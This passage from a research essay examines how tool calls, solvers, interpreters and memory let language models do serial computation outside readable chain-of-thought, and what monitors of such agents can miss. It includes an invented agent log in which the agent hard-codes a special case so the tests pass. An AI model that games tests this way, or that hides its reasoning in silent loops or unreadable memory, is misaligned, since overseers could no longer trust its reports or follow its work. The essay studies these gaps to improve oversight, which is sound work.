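Sheffield and colleagues apply their measure to an "AI system", which can be a single model, an agent with stored memories or a swarm of agents that communicate. But when a model uses a computer through tool calls, they exclude the computer from the system, just as they would exclude a person the model talks to. The 60-layer model therefore has a depth of 5,160 with or without a Python interpreter.

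An interpreter can greatly reduce the amount of text the model needs, however. Suppose a task requires *K* operations that must happen one after another, and the model has an opaque serial depth of *D*. Without tools, the model needs at least *K*/*D* forward passes, and so at least that many tokens. If *K* is ten million and *D* is 5,160, that is about 1,940 tokens. An interpreter doesn't change *D*, but it performs most of the *K* operations. The model only has to write the program, which may take a few dozen tokens whether the program runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

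Opaque serial depth is thus relevant to premise 4, that long serial computation in a Transformer must pass through text, but not to premise 3, that the model must do the computation itself. A developer could report the same depth every year while the agent's tools took over more kinds of calculation.

Counting the interpreter as part of the system would not solve the problem. If only the call and the final result counted as readable, a loop that ran a million times would have a thousand times the depth of one that ran a thousand times, even though both programs were equally short and easy to read. Sheffield and colleagues found a similar problem inside DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which repeats a simple normalisation so often that it adds 12,200 to the model's depth. They regard this as a flaw in their measure, because each normalisation handles only 16 numbers from earlier layers and has no learned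 parameters, so it could not hide dangerous reasoning. An arithmetic loop in Python is harmless for much the same reason, and its source code is also in the log.

### A thousand steps by hand and by program

A small calculation shows what moves out of the text. It starts with *x* = 2. Each of its thousand steps replaces *x* with the remainder when *x*² + 1 is divided by the prime number 999,983. The first seven results are 5, 26, 677, 458,330, 960,074, 755,346 and 279,186, with no obvious pattern after the first few.

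Without the added 1, a thousand squarings would amount to raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which a standard theorem about primes reduces to a few dozen multiplications. No comparable formula is known when the 1 is included, so the straightforward way to get the thousandth value is to calculate the 999 before it.

To get from 755,346 to 279,186, a person would write something like this:

755,346² + 1 = 570,547,579,717  
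570,557 × 999,983 = 570,547,300,531  
570,547,579,717 − 570,547,300,531 = 279,186

A model that could do each multiplication in its activations might need about 40 tokens per round. If it also had to write out the long multiplication and division, it might need 200. These estimates are illustrative because the true figures depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens and how much it can do without writing it out. At these rates, all thousand rounds would take 40,000 to 200,000 tokens, and the upper figure would not fit in the 60-layer model's context. Accuracy would also be a problem, because a model that got each round right 99.9% of the time would have only a 37% chance of getting all thousand right.

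With an interpreter, it can write this instead:

`x=2`  
`for i in range(1000): x=(x*x+1)%999983`  
`print(x)`

That is about 40 tokens, and a million rounds would take only a few more digits. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, draw the same contrast for computations in general. A loop takes a few dozen tokens however often it runs, whereas a written account grows with every round. For a large system of linear equations, a program needs one call to a numerical library, but the length of the full written working grows with the cube of the number of equations. They conclude that for any limit on tokens, some problems are too large to work through in text but small enough to solve with a program. Researchers still have to measure how much text models save on ordinary tasks, because the argument does not establish this.

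A monitor reading the log of the short program can see the rule, the starting value, the number of rounds and the result, but not the 999 intermediate values. Because this program always produces the same values, anyone can recover them by running it again with a `print` inside the loop. The program is arguably easier to check than 40,000 tokens of arithmetic, in which an error at round 312 would make every later number wrong.

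Rerunning the program cannot recover what else the model might have written if it had done the long calculation itself. For example, it might have written a question halfway through about what the number was for, and using a short program removes that opportunity. Whether models often write such things during routine work is a separate question from how much arithmetic they offload.

The thousand rounds are not provably beyond a single forward pass. Each round needs at most three of the operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow, so the calculation has a depth of at most 3,000, which is below even the bound for Gemma 3 1B. In practice the model would probably manage far fewer rounds, because the sums inside each layer use most of its depth. A 60-layer model has only about 120 blocks in which to transform a value. The bounds are upper limits, so they can rule out silent computation only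 when a task needs more serial work than they allow. For shorter tasks, the only way to find out whether a model needs text is to test it without any.

### Calls and results as a serial channel

An agent can also do the same calculation with a much weaker tool than an interpreter. Suppose it has only a calculator and is not allowed to write a chain of thought. It sends `(755346*755346+1)%999983`, receives 279186, puts that number into its next call, and repeats this for a thousand rounds. Each result enters the prompt as text, so the depth count restarts just as it does when the model writes a reasoning token. The tool log contains all 999 intermediate values, even though the chain of thought is empty.

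The options for this task compare as follows, again with illustrative token counts:

| Method | Text the model writes | Where the intermediate values appear |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40,000 to 200,000 tokens | Chain of thought |
| Calculator, one call per round | 25,000 tokens | Tool log |
| One program | 40 tokens | Nowhere |
| One program that prints every round | 40 tokens | Tool log |

Tool calls meet Redwood's standard for readable outputs, since models learn to write code and structured data by imitating human examples. A sequence of calls and results is itself a readable serial channel. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would find nothing in the last three cases. A monitor that also reads the tool log would miss the intermediate values only when the agent runs many rounds in one call without printing those values.

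Theoretical work confirms that repeated calls to a model can replace a long chain of thought. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) studies programs that call a model many times and store information between calls. Its main example is determining whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The model only determines whether a direct link runs from one point to another. An outer program records which points it has reached, chooses the next pair to check, and continues until it reaches the destination or has nothing left to check. Together, the program and model solve the problem on any network. If another widely believed conjecture about TC⁰ holds, no Transformer of fixed depth and moderate size can do so in one forward pass, even though each check is trivial.

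Gai and colleagues also tried to train the model to gain the outer program's benefits without using it. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% accuracy when a program organised 85 calls to it. A copy trained on transcripts of those runs levelled off at about 36% when it had to answer in a single call, though a larger model closed the gap. On modular arithmetic, a model trained to write a longer chain of thought matched and then beat a model with a shorter chain and an outer search program. Written steps and outside calls seem to be partly interchangeable sources of serial computation, so an overseer who sees less of one should check whether the agent is using more of the other.

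In the route-finding example, the outer program stores the list of points already visited, and this list may not appear in the model's text. A monitor can follow the search if the log records every question and answer, but if the log contains only the final answer, the monitor can't see any of the search, just as with a silent loop.

How much serial work a tool makes possible depends on what it can store. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) examines models that carry a fixed amount of memory from one token to the next. A tool that can be in only a fixed number of states adds almost nothing to what these models can compute. But with a single tape of unlimited length that they can read, write and move along, they can carry out any computation an ordinary computer could, given time. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) makes a similar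 distinction for language models. A document store that the model can only read supplies extra input in limited pieces, while one that it can also write to and look things up in later becomes working memory.

This means that a plain text file can be as important as an interpreter. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, can simulate a universal Turing machine when it is connected to an external memory that it can read and write, with no change to its weights. A universal Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. An agent that can edit `notes.txt` has a similar memory, as long as the file can grow. It could write its intermediate steps there and leave its chain of thought empty, so a monitor would have to read the file or the calls that changed it.

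### Memory that people can and cannot read

So far, everything that passes between the model and its tools has been text, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a system with a memory that stores activations. It reads vectors from the memory, processes them further and writes new vectors back, without turning any of them into words. The next session can start where the last one stopped, so the unreadable computation behind a stored item can get longer each time the system processes it. The number of layers, the model's width and the length of the context then no longer limit the depth of that computation. One could still base a limit on the number of writes, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to be reassuring.

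Suppose the 60-layer model carries out one full forward pass between reading such a memory and writing to it. After 100 sessions, each building on the last, the longest unreadable path could be 100 × 5,160 = 516,000. If the agent kept its notes in English instead, the figure would stay at 5,160, because each session would begin from text that a person could read. Sheffield and colleagues treat written summaries of a long context and text messages between agents the same way, so these don't increase the depth either.

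Ordinary tools such as a calculator, a solver or a text file can receive only the tokens the model writes, so their input is readable. Raising the opaque depth requires a channel that carries activations, which a developer has to build deliberately. A tool that contains another language model is a harder case, because reasoning may then happen in a model whose text the monitor doesn't see.

It is not always clear whether a memory should count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies a Google model that drafts a block of text and revises it in up to 48 steps, passing both tokens and vectors from one step to the next. If the vectors count as unreadable, the model's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. To find out which classification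 was more reasonable, Engels and colleagues restricted the information in each vector to the eight most probable tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and coding, which suggests that tokens could express everything it had been using in the vectors. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for models with other designs or more reinforcement learning.

A developer could test an agent's memory in the same way, by replacing each stored item with a written version and checking whether performance falls. When Codex shortens a long conversation, it keeps an encrypted item. The encryption hides this item from the customer, but not necessarily from OpenAI. If the item decrypts to text, the opaque depth stays the same and OpenAI can give the text to a monitor. If it contained activations, decrypting it would not help the monitor, and the unreadable path could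 grow each time Codex shortened a conversation.

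## Calculators, solvers and code interpreters

How much a model still has to write depends on which part of the task its tool doesn't do. A calculator does arithmetic on numbers the model supplies. A solver searches for the best answer that meets conditions the model describes. A code interpreter runs any procedure the model can write, including one that does arithmetic or calls a solver.

Suppose a van holds 40 crates and five orders are waiting. Order A takes 12 crates and pays €60, B takes 15 and pays €80, C takes 9 and pays €40, D takes 17 and pays €90, and E takes 8 and pays €45. With only a calculator, the model has to decide which of the 32 possible loads to try and add up each one. With a solver, it can write this:

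maximise 60a + 80b + 40c + 90d + 45e  
subject to 12a + 15b + 9c + 17d + 8e ≤ 40, where each letter is 0 or 1

The solver returns B, D and E, which fill the van exactly and pay €215. With sixty orders there would be about 10¹⁸ possible loads, but the description would be only twelve times as long, and none of the search would appear in the model's text.

The model still has to describe the right problem. If D is bleach and E is flour, they may not be allowed to travel together. In that case, the model has to add the condition d + e ≤ 1, and the best load becomes A, C and D, which pays €190. If the model leaves out the condition, the solver returns the €215 load and marks it as optimal, which is correct for the problem as written, but the company can't use that load.

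| Tool | What it takes over | What the model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic | Choose every operation and the order in which to do them |
| Solver | Search among the options | Define the options, the conditions and the goal, and check that the answer fits the real problem |
| Interpreter | Every step of a program | Devise the procedure, supply the data and interpret the output |

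Models often make mistakes even when the tool works correctly. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a counting problem on which Qwen3-30B-Thinking first reasoned entirely in text and arrived at 2,420 ÷ 32 = 75.625, which had to be wrong because a count must be a whole number. The model then called Python once, using code that contained the same faulty assumptions. The program rounded down and returned 75, which the model accepted. The correct answer was 88.

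*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) examined 960 attempts at competition problems and found that in 36% of the wrong answers, all the code had run without an error. Crashes often didn't prevent success, since 39% of the correct answers included code that crashed. An error message prompts the model to revise its code, whereas a plausible number may lead it to stop reasoning too early.

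### From worked steps to programs

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) traces this division of labour to two 2022 methods: program-aided language models (PAL), from Luyu Gao and colleagues, and program-of-thoughts prompting, from Wenhu Chen and colleagues. Until then, a model that worked step by step also did its own arithmetic and often got it wrong. The new methods had the model write a program instead of the worked steps.

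For example, suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 18 rolls and sells 147. A model using chain of thought would write that 12 times 18 is 216 and that 216 minus 147 is 69. A program-aided model writes `rolls = 12 * 18` and `left = rolls - 147`, and the interpreter computes 69. The reasoning is still visible, but in code instead of sentences, with variable names that show what each number means.

In these early methods, the program's output was usually the answer. Later systems returned the output to the model, which could then reason further and write more code. Researchers call this tool-integrated reasoning. It spares the model some writing but also adds some, because the model has to interpret each new result.

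### Methods that are short only as code

Lin and Xu proved two results about what tools add to a model. One uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns a random output to each input and always gives the same output for the same input. If the output has *m* bits, a model that cannot query the box has to guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million, so an agent that solves a problem 80% of the time with the box would solve it less than once in a million attempts without it.

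The random oracle represents tools that hold information the language model lacks, such as a private database. It is a poor stand-in for a code interpreter because Python follows public rules, which a language model could in principle follow in text if it could write enough of it.

Lin and Xu's other result concerns how much text that would take. Whatever the token limit, some problems can be solved within it only by writing a program. To state this exactly, they group transcripts into strategies, putting two transcripts in the same strategy if they solve the problem by the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible under a budget of *B* tokens if the model has some chance of producing a transcript of it that fits. The budget covers the prompt, everything the model writes, and everything passed to and from the tool.

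The proof compares the same algorithm in two forms and assumes that the written form has to go through every step. It therefore shows only that a *method* can't be carried out in text, not that the problem can't be solved in text. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million one at a time would overflow any context window, but a model that knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can write the answer, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line. The formula is a different strategy by Lin and Xu's definition.

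The proof also treats the program's length as constant, which is realistic only if the data stay outside the prompt. A system of 1,000 linear equations can have a million coefficients. A short program can load them from a file and solve the system, but listing them in the prompt would take well over a million tokens.

In an informal appendix, Lin and Xu extend the argument to solvers, proof checkers, software tests and external memory. For example, a checker can reject a wrong answer in a few tokens, while a model working alone might need pages of reasoning to find the mistake.

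Even when a short program can solve a problem, a model can still reason for 10,000 tokens before using it or check the result by hand afterwards.

### What models use code for

To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with access to Python. They compared it with a text-only baseline on two years of the AIME, an American school competition, and on 512 of the hardest problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the share of problems each model solved at least once in the stated number of attempts.

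| Test | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Lin and Xu describe the model with Python as trained by reinforcement learning and the baseline only as Qwen3-8B, so training may explain part of the difference. With 256 attempts per problem, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems were solvable only with Python and 1.8% only without it. Training is less likely to explain these results, because earlier research found that text-only reinforcement learning helps mainly with the first few attempts.

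Lin and Xu tested whether Python helped only on problems that call for a lot of computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how much each solution depended on standard algorithms as opposed to mathematical insight. The gain was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but Python still added about 9 percentage points on the least algorithmic ones.

The model used code in three ways. The simplest was to run a tedious calculation after it had planned the solution. It also tested conjectures on small examples before attempting a proof. In other cases, it reasoned in text until it had turned the problem into one that a program could solve.

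One problem of this third kind concerns polygons with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, drawn inside a circle of radius *a* + *b*. It asks how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, make such a polygon possible. The model worked out in text that the question depends on whether this equation has a suitable solution for *x*:

*m* · arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* · arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

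The model then wrote a short program to test all 10,000 pairs, and the program printed 940. The text doesn't show these tests, but it does show the derivation, which is the part that took mathematical skill.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar emphasis in a 30-billion-parameter model they had trained to use Python. On the problems it solved, the model used code more often to explore, for example by computing small cases to find a pattern, than to do exact arithmetic. Exploration can replace reasoning in a different way from calculation, because the model finds by experiment what it might otherwise have had to work out.

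Developers can also change when the model starts using code. Lin and Xu noticed that their model did most of its reasoning before its first code call, so they adjusted the training to favour earlier calls. The first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change significantly, but a monitor that had to approve the first call would have had only about a quarter as much text to read.

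### Whether tools shorten the text

The clearest evidence that tools reduce verbal reasoning comes from Bai and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python and compared it with two reasoning models of similar size that worked only in text:

| Model | Python | Average accuracy | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with tools | Yes | 34.4% | 1,726 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, stopped at about 10,000 tokens | No | 33.0% | 9,705 tokens |
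| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 44.7% | 13,831 tokens |

The model with Python matched the first text-only model in less than a fifth of the length. But Qwen3-8B ran under a limit that cut off many of its answers, and the more accurate text-only model wrote eight times as much as the model with Python. Bai and colleagues also point out that their model started from a base model that had never learned to write long chains of thought, whereas the other two had. Some of the difference in length therefore existed before anyone added a tool.

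One of their examples suggests that the missing text was mostly doubts and second attempts, which one call to a calculator doesn't replace. The task was to find the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)*z* + (96 + 144i)/*z*, where *z* is a complex number of size 4. The model with Python reduced this in text to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, and recalled that the maximum of such an expression is the square root of 324² + 432². It used Python only to calculate that this is 540. The text-only model reached the same number, then repeatedly wrote "Wait", checked its squares and solved the problem again by another method, which accounted for most of the extra length.

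A better comparison uses the same model with and without training in tool use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to use Python. One version wrote about 30% fewer tokens than the original on AIME 2024, with nearly the same accuracy (72.1% against 72.9%). For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reduction was about 50%.

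These savings came from training the model to leave calculations to Python. Without this training, reasoning models often worked out a calculation in text before running it, or rechecked Python's answer in text afterward. Li, Tang and colleagues inserted remarks where this happened in 30 solutions, such as "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations", and trained the model on the edited solutions. In a later round, they also discarded any solution in which the model calculated in text for too long or questioned Python's result.

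They also trained a version of the same 32B model on solutions that encouraged it to use Python, without these corrections. It was about as accurate as the best of the edited versions, which used 40–50% fewer tokens. Most of the unedited version's code checked results it had already worked out in text. Li, Tang and colleagues put the share at 68% in one passage and 82% in another. Both versions had the same interpreter, so the difference in length came from habits learned in training rather than from access to the tool.

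Cheng and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against a simple link between tools and short text. When they offered Python to two Qwen3 reasoning models, the models almost never used it, averaging 0.07 and 0.00 calls per problem, and their responses still ran to 15,300 and 17,100 tokens. Accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger one. Merely offering the tool seems to have disrupted these models' reasoning, even though in theory a tool can't reduce what a model is able to do, because the model can ignore it.

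Cheng and colleagues also measured two stronger models that did use Python. GPT-OSS-120B called it on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%. Their responses averaged 21,600 and 27,400 tokens respectively, while the typical piece of code was only 137 tokens long for the first and 325 for the second. Comparing these figures may overstate the amount of verbal reasoning. The paper describes the totals only as "response length", and a trajectory in its notation contains the model's text, its code and the output that Python returned, so the totals may include all three. A model may also call Python dozens of times, so its code may add up to far more than one typical piece.

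A smaller model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions averaged 29.3 Python calls and 37,200 tokens per problem. If its code snippets were as long as its teacher's, they came to about 4,000 tokens, or 11% of the total. The rest was reasoning and perhaps tool output. The version trained on MiniMax-M2.7's solutions averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens, of which about 400 would be code. Unless Python's output was very long, almost all of that response was reasoning in words.

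Cheng and colleagues found that, after further training, their own models gave shorter answers with Python than without it. They attribute this to code replacing long manual arithmetic. But reinforcement learning also made some of these models write more and call Python more often as training went on. Tools can shorten each step while leading the model to attempt more steps.

Training on tool use can also weaken a model's ability to reason without tools. Cheng and colleagues trained one model only on solutions that used Python. When they took Python away, its accuracy fell to 34.1%, from 54.3% before training, and 44% of its responses reached the length limit. It kept writing programs it couldn't run and inventing their output. In one case it repeated variations on a line of code more than 1,500 times. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data restored most of the lost accuracy. Without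 such a precaution, an overseer can't assume that an agent without its tools will go back to writing out good reasoning.

### Taking the tools away

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, tested agents in which the tools were only one part of a harness, the program that runs the tools and manages the model's prompts. They tested Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6 in each of two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, on AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions. They then removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from the model's input.

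Without tools, accuracy fell in three of the four combinations of model and test for ZeroClaw but rose in three of four for OpenCode. The best-documented case is Kimi-K2.6 with OpenCode, which attempted each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems four times with tools and four times without. It gave 104 correct answers with tools and 116 without. It solved all 30 problems at least once with tools, but without them it solved 29 and got each of those right on all four attempts.

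Kimi-K2.6 therefore needed tools for almost none of these problems, and was more reliable when it worked in text. Removing the tools also shortened the prompt and simplified the choice of what to do next, so the improvement may be due to those changes rather than to the absence of tools itself. The experiment also does not test whether the model needed its written reasoning, because it could write freely both with and without tools.

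Zhou and colleagues also compared complete harnesses with the same models answering without tools. With OpenCode, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24.6% fewer tokens on AIME 2026. Gemma-4-31B with OpenCode wrote only 0.6% fewer on a set of hard questions from many fields, and its correct answers fell from 164 to 140. On the science questions, Gemma wrote more tokens with ZeroClaw than it did alone. These token counts include code as well as reasoning, so they are at best a loose guide to how much verbal reasoning the tools replaced.

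Pooled averages can also mislead. Among Gemma's wrong answers with ZeroClaw on the hard questions, 61% of recorded steps involved tools, but nearly all of those steps came from a single attempt out of 75. When Zhou and colleagues gave each attempt equal weight, the share fell to 1.3%. A developer who pools logs could conclude that agents have moved most of their work into tools when in fact only one agent got stuck in a loop.

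### Problems where code helps little

Bai and colleagues found that Python helped substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only slightly in geometry, even after training. They explain that solving a geometry problem depends on setting up the right construction, and that accurate computation doesn't help if the construction is wrong.

This is partly a limit of their 7-billion-parameter model and does not apply to all of geometry. The polygon problem is also geometric, and it became a search over 10,000 cases once a model had found the right equation. In another of Lin and Xu's examples, the model placed a triangle on a coordinate grid and used Python to calculate the lengths. The interpreter can help with a geometry problem whenever the model can translate it into code. A general proof is harder to hand over to the interpreter, because checking any number of examples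 does not prove that a statement always holds.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tested more directly whether extra text helps a model that has an interpreter. When the model was about to stop reasoning and write its code, they replaced the marker that ends its reasoning with a word such as "wait", which made it continue. The extra reasoning improved results on mathematics, ordering and optimisation tasks but had mixed effects on spatial, logical and search tasks.

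The extra text helped even on optimisation, which solvers do well. It gave the model another chance, before it ran anything, to find mistakes a solver can't correct, such as a missing condition or a badly chosen goal. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also found that the models that did best with an interpreter checked intermediate results and revised failed attempts more often than weaker ones. Using a tool well thus seems to involve a fair amount of reasoning around it, though these results show only that the text was useful, not that the models would have failed without it.

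### Which hard tasks still need text

The evidence supports a distinction by where the difficulty of a task lies:

| Source of difficulty | Example | What the tool removes | Remaining need for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps under a known rule | A thousand rounds of multiplication and remainders | Nearly all the steps | Very little |
| Many options that are easy to describe | Loading a van or planning its route | The search | Very little, unless the conditions are hard to identify |
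| A calculation hidden behind a difficult reformulation | The polygon problem | The calculation | The reformulation |
| A new construction or general argument | A geometric proof | Examples and checks | Most of the reasoning |

The argument from serial computation is strongest for the first two kinds of task when a model works alone. These are also the tasks that a solver or interpreter handles best, so tools remove the need for written reasoning in the cases where theory had most firmly established that need.

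The reasoning left to the model is usually much shorter. To use a solver for the van, the model has to recognise a loading problem and write down its conditions. A capable model may manage this without any reasoning text. For the polygons, Lin and Xu's 8-billion-parameter model derived its equation in writing. It is uncertain whether a stronger model would need to, now that GPT-6 Astra can solve hard competition problems without written working. If a stronger model could find the equation without writing out its reasoning, its log might contain only the program and the number 940.

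A model can therefore do more by combining tools with silent reasoning than with either alone. A task may be far too long for a model to do silently, but if a tool does the long part, the model only has to do the rest silently. A developer who measures no-CoT capability without tools would miss this, because the model would fail at the calculation even if it could set the problem up.

Designers could also move the remaining reasoning out of words. *TAC-CoT* (2026) combines tool calls with continuous-thought tokens, which are vectors that the model uses in place of written reasoning. In a comparison without tools, adding three of these vectors to each segment raised average accuracy slightly, from 42.0% to 45.4%. A monitor could read such an agent's tool calls but would have no written reasoning between them to explain why the model made them.

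## Trying things out instead of thinking ahead

Tools can also spare a model the work of predicting. An agent that can run a program can make a change, look at the result and try again if the result is wrong, instead of working out beforehand what the change will do.

Suppose the delivery company has a function that calculates how many vans a load needs when each van holds 40 crates. The function divides the number of crates by 40 and drops the remainder, so it returns 1 for 41 crates. One programmer sees that this leaves out the last, part-full van, works out that adding 39 before dividing will round the answer up, and needs only one change and one test run. Another programmer keeps changing the line and running the tests until they pass. Both end up with the same code, but only the first needed to know why it was right before running it.

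### A bug fixed in six test runs

An agent working in the second way might leave a log like the invented one below. The log's only prose is "Fixing vans_needed" at the start and "All tests pass" at the end. The original tests cover loads of 0, 39, 40, 41 and 80 crates, which need 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 vans. In the code, `//` divides and drops the remainder.

| Run | What the agent did first | Test result | What a monitor could infer |
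|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 39 and 41 fail | The agent is finding out where the function goes wrong. |
| 2 | Tried `crates // 40 + 1` | 0, 40 and 80 fail | It guessed that the answer was always one van short. |
| 3 | Tried `(crates + 20) // 40` | 41 fails | It guessed that the function should round to the nearest van. |
| 4 | Added `if crates == 41: return 2` | All pass | It fitted the code to one test, either to cheat or as a stopgap. |
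| 5 | Added a test for 81 crates, which need 3 vans | 81 fails | It is looking for loads that the special case misses. |
| 6 | Removed the special case and tried `(crates + 39) // 40` | All pass | The function is now right for every load. |

Without visible reasoning, a monitor loses little in the first three runs, because each edit is a guess that it can read and each result shows whether the guess was right. It loses more in run 4. If the agent had stopped there, "All tests pass" would have been true, but the function would have sent two vans for 81 crates. A monitor could flag the special case in the code, but it couldn't see what the agent meant to do next, and a sentence such as "hard-code this for now" would have helped.

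Run 5 makes cheating much less likely, but it comes one step later. A monitor that reviews finished work can still take it into account, but it is too late for a monitor that has to approve each action before it takes effect.

### Feedback that reasoning cannot supply

The agent could have worked out the van function by thinking, but in other tasks the environment contains information that thinking can't produce. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) points out that thinking for longer only reorganises the information an agent already has, while taking another step in the environment can add to it. For example, an agent booking a hotel can't find a better listing just by reasoning about the ones it has already opened.

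They tested this with Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of copied websites for testing agents. When the agent declared a task finished, they prompted it to check again, which raised its success rate from 23% to at least 28%. Using a similar number of tokens to think longer before each action, or to sample several actions and take a vote, gained less than 3%. The comparison doesn't fully separate checking from thinking, because the prompt to check again also told the agent to think again.

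Shen and colleagues then trained agents under a step limit that grew from 10 to 30. As the limit rose, the agents took more steps, went back and searched more often, and wrote less before each action. The total amount of text doesn't necessarily fall when this happens, because each extra step adds some reasoning.

Writing a chain of thought before acting still helped, but it often wasn't necessary for these tasks. Without any training, the agent succeeded on 23.8% of the tasks when it wrote a chain of thought before each action (*p*₁ in the necessity test) and on 14.8% when it didn't (*p*₀).

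Feedback and files also hold results that the agent would otherwise have to keep in its reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleted up to 80% of the blocks in an agent's reasoning after each step, choosing the most predictable ones, and kept every tool call and result. Over 260 coding, office, security and web tasks, the average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. In a separate test, they cleared the reasoning once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, and the final score did not change. When they hid feedback the agent had already received, the agent made another call to get it back. The agent had already written the reasoning they deleted, so these experiments do not show that it could have done the tasks without writing it.

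### Two habits in trained agents

Reinforcement learning that rewards success could teach an agent to think longer or to try more often. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these habits in models of 4 and 7 billion parameters with access to a code interpreter, tracking the number of tool calls, the length of the text in each round and the share of calls that succeeded.

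Some models settled into a reactive mode, where they thought briefly and made frequent tool calls, while others settled into a deliberative mode, where they thought longer and made fewer calls. The strongest models were consistently deliberative, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded. Reactive models had substantially lower success rates because many of their quick calls failed or returned nothing useful.

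The reward included a bonus of 0.1 for each tool call, up to a cap, and in the most successful versions of the training it also penalised very long answers. It did not directly favour long thinking, so longer thinking seems to have increased the reward by leading to correct answers. But this is a correlation, and stronger models may simply write better code.

The model's earlier training also mattered. When Yu and colleagues started with a model that already wrote long chains of thought, its tool calls fell to almost none during training, despite the bonus. It had learned to solve such problems in text and kept doing so.

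In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for tasks with more varied feedback. They first trained it on example runs with some of the reasoning removed, then applied reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only success, the model wrote more reasoning in all four environments.

They also tried adding a signal for reasoning the agent could skip. To find such reasoning, they took a successful run, removed the reasoning from one turn and measured how likely the model still was to take the same actions from that turn on. If the probability barely fell, they trained the model to act without reasoning first on such turns. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per run.

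| Environment | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for success only | Reward plus skip signal | Turns with no reasoning, with skip signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) | 1,966 | 2,573 | 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 1,232 | 2,670 | 535 | 56% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 3,330 | 8,574 | 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch (questions that need searches) | 1,856 | 3,507 | 822 | 6% |

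The two kinds of reinforcement learning produced success rates within 2.3 percentage points of each other in every environment, so most of the text the success-only agents wrote was unnecessary for success. The method never removes the reasoning from the first turn, so an opening plan can remain. The figure for DeepSearch may be low because agents need to interpret each set of results before choosing the next search.

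Training for success can therefore increase or decrease the amount of text an agent writes before acting. It lengthened the thinking before each action where one well-chosen program was more useful than several poor ones, and shortened it on websites where the agent could find the missing information in a few clicks. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: this kind of training produces thinking when thinking improves the agent's eventual choice of action, provided the starting model has abilities that thinking can trigger. Easy retries weaken the pressure to think because the agent can correct a bad first choice.

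### Prompts that favour action

Developers can also shift the balance between reasoning and acting without training the model. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) studied about 154,000 runs by 38 models on four sets of programming and command-line tasks. They argue that a model that reasons for too long starts to assume things about its environment instead of checking them. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that too much deliberation can take the place of interaction and lower an agent's success rate.

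Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that encouraged models to use tools, and found that model families responded to different wording. Claude models responded to a number, as in "You should use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times", though the exact number didn't matter. The same prompt also told the model that very long thinking was fine. Gemini and Grok models often met a numerical target by making empty calls, so the researchers asked them to use tools as much as possible without giving a number. The researchers describe these shifts in general terms, so it is unclear how much reasoning text the tool calls replaced.

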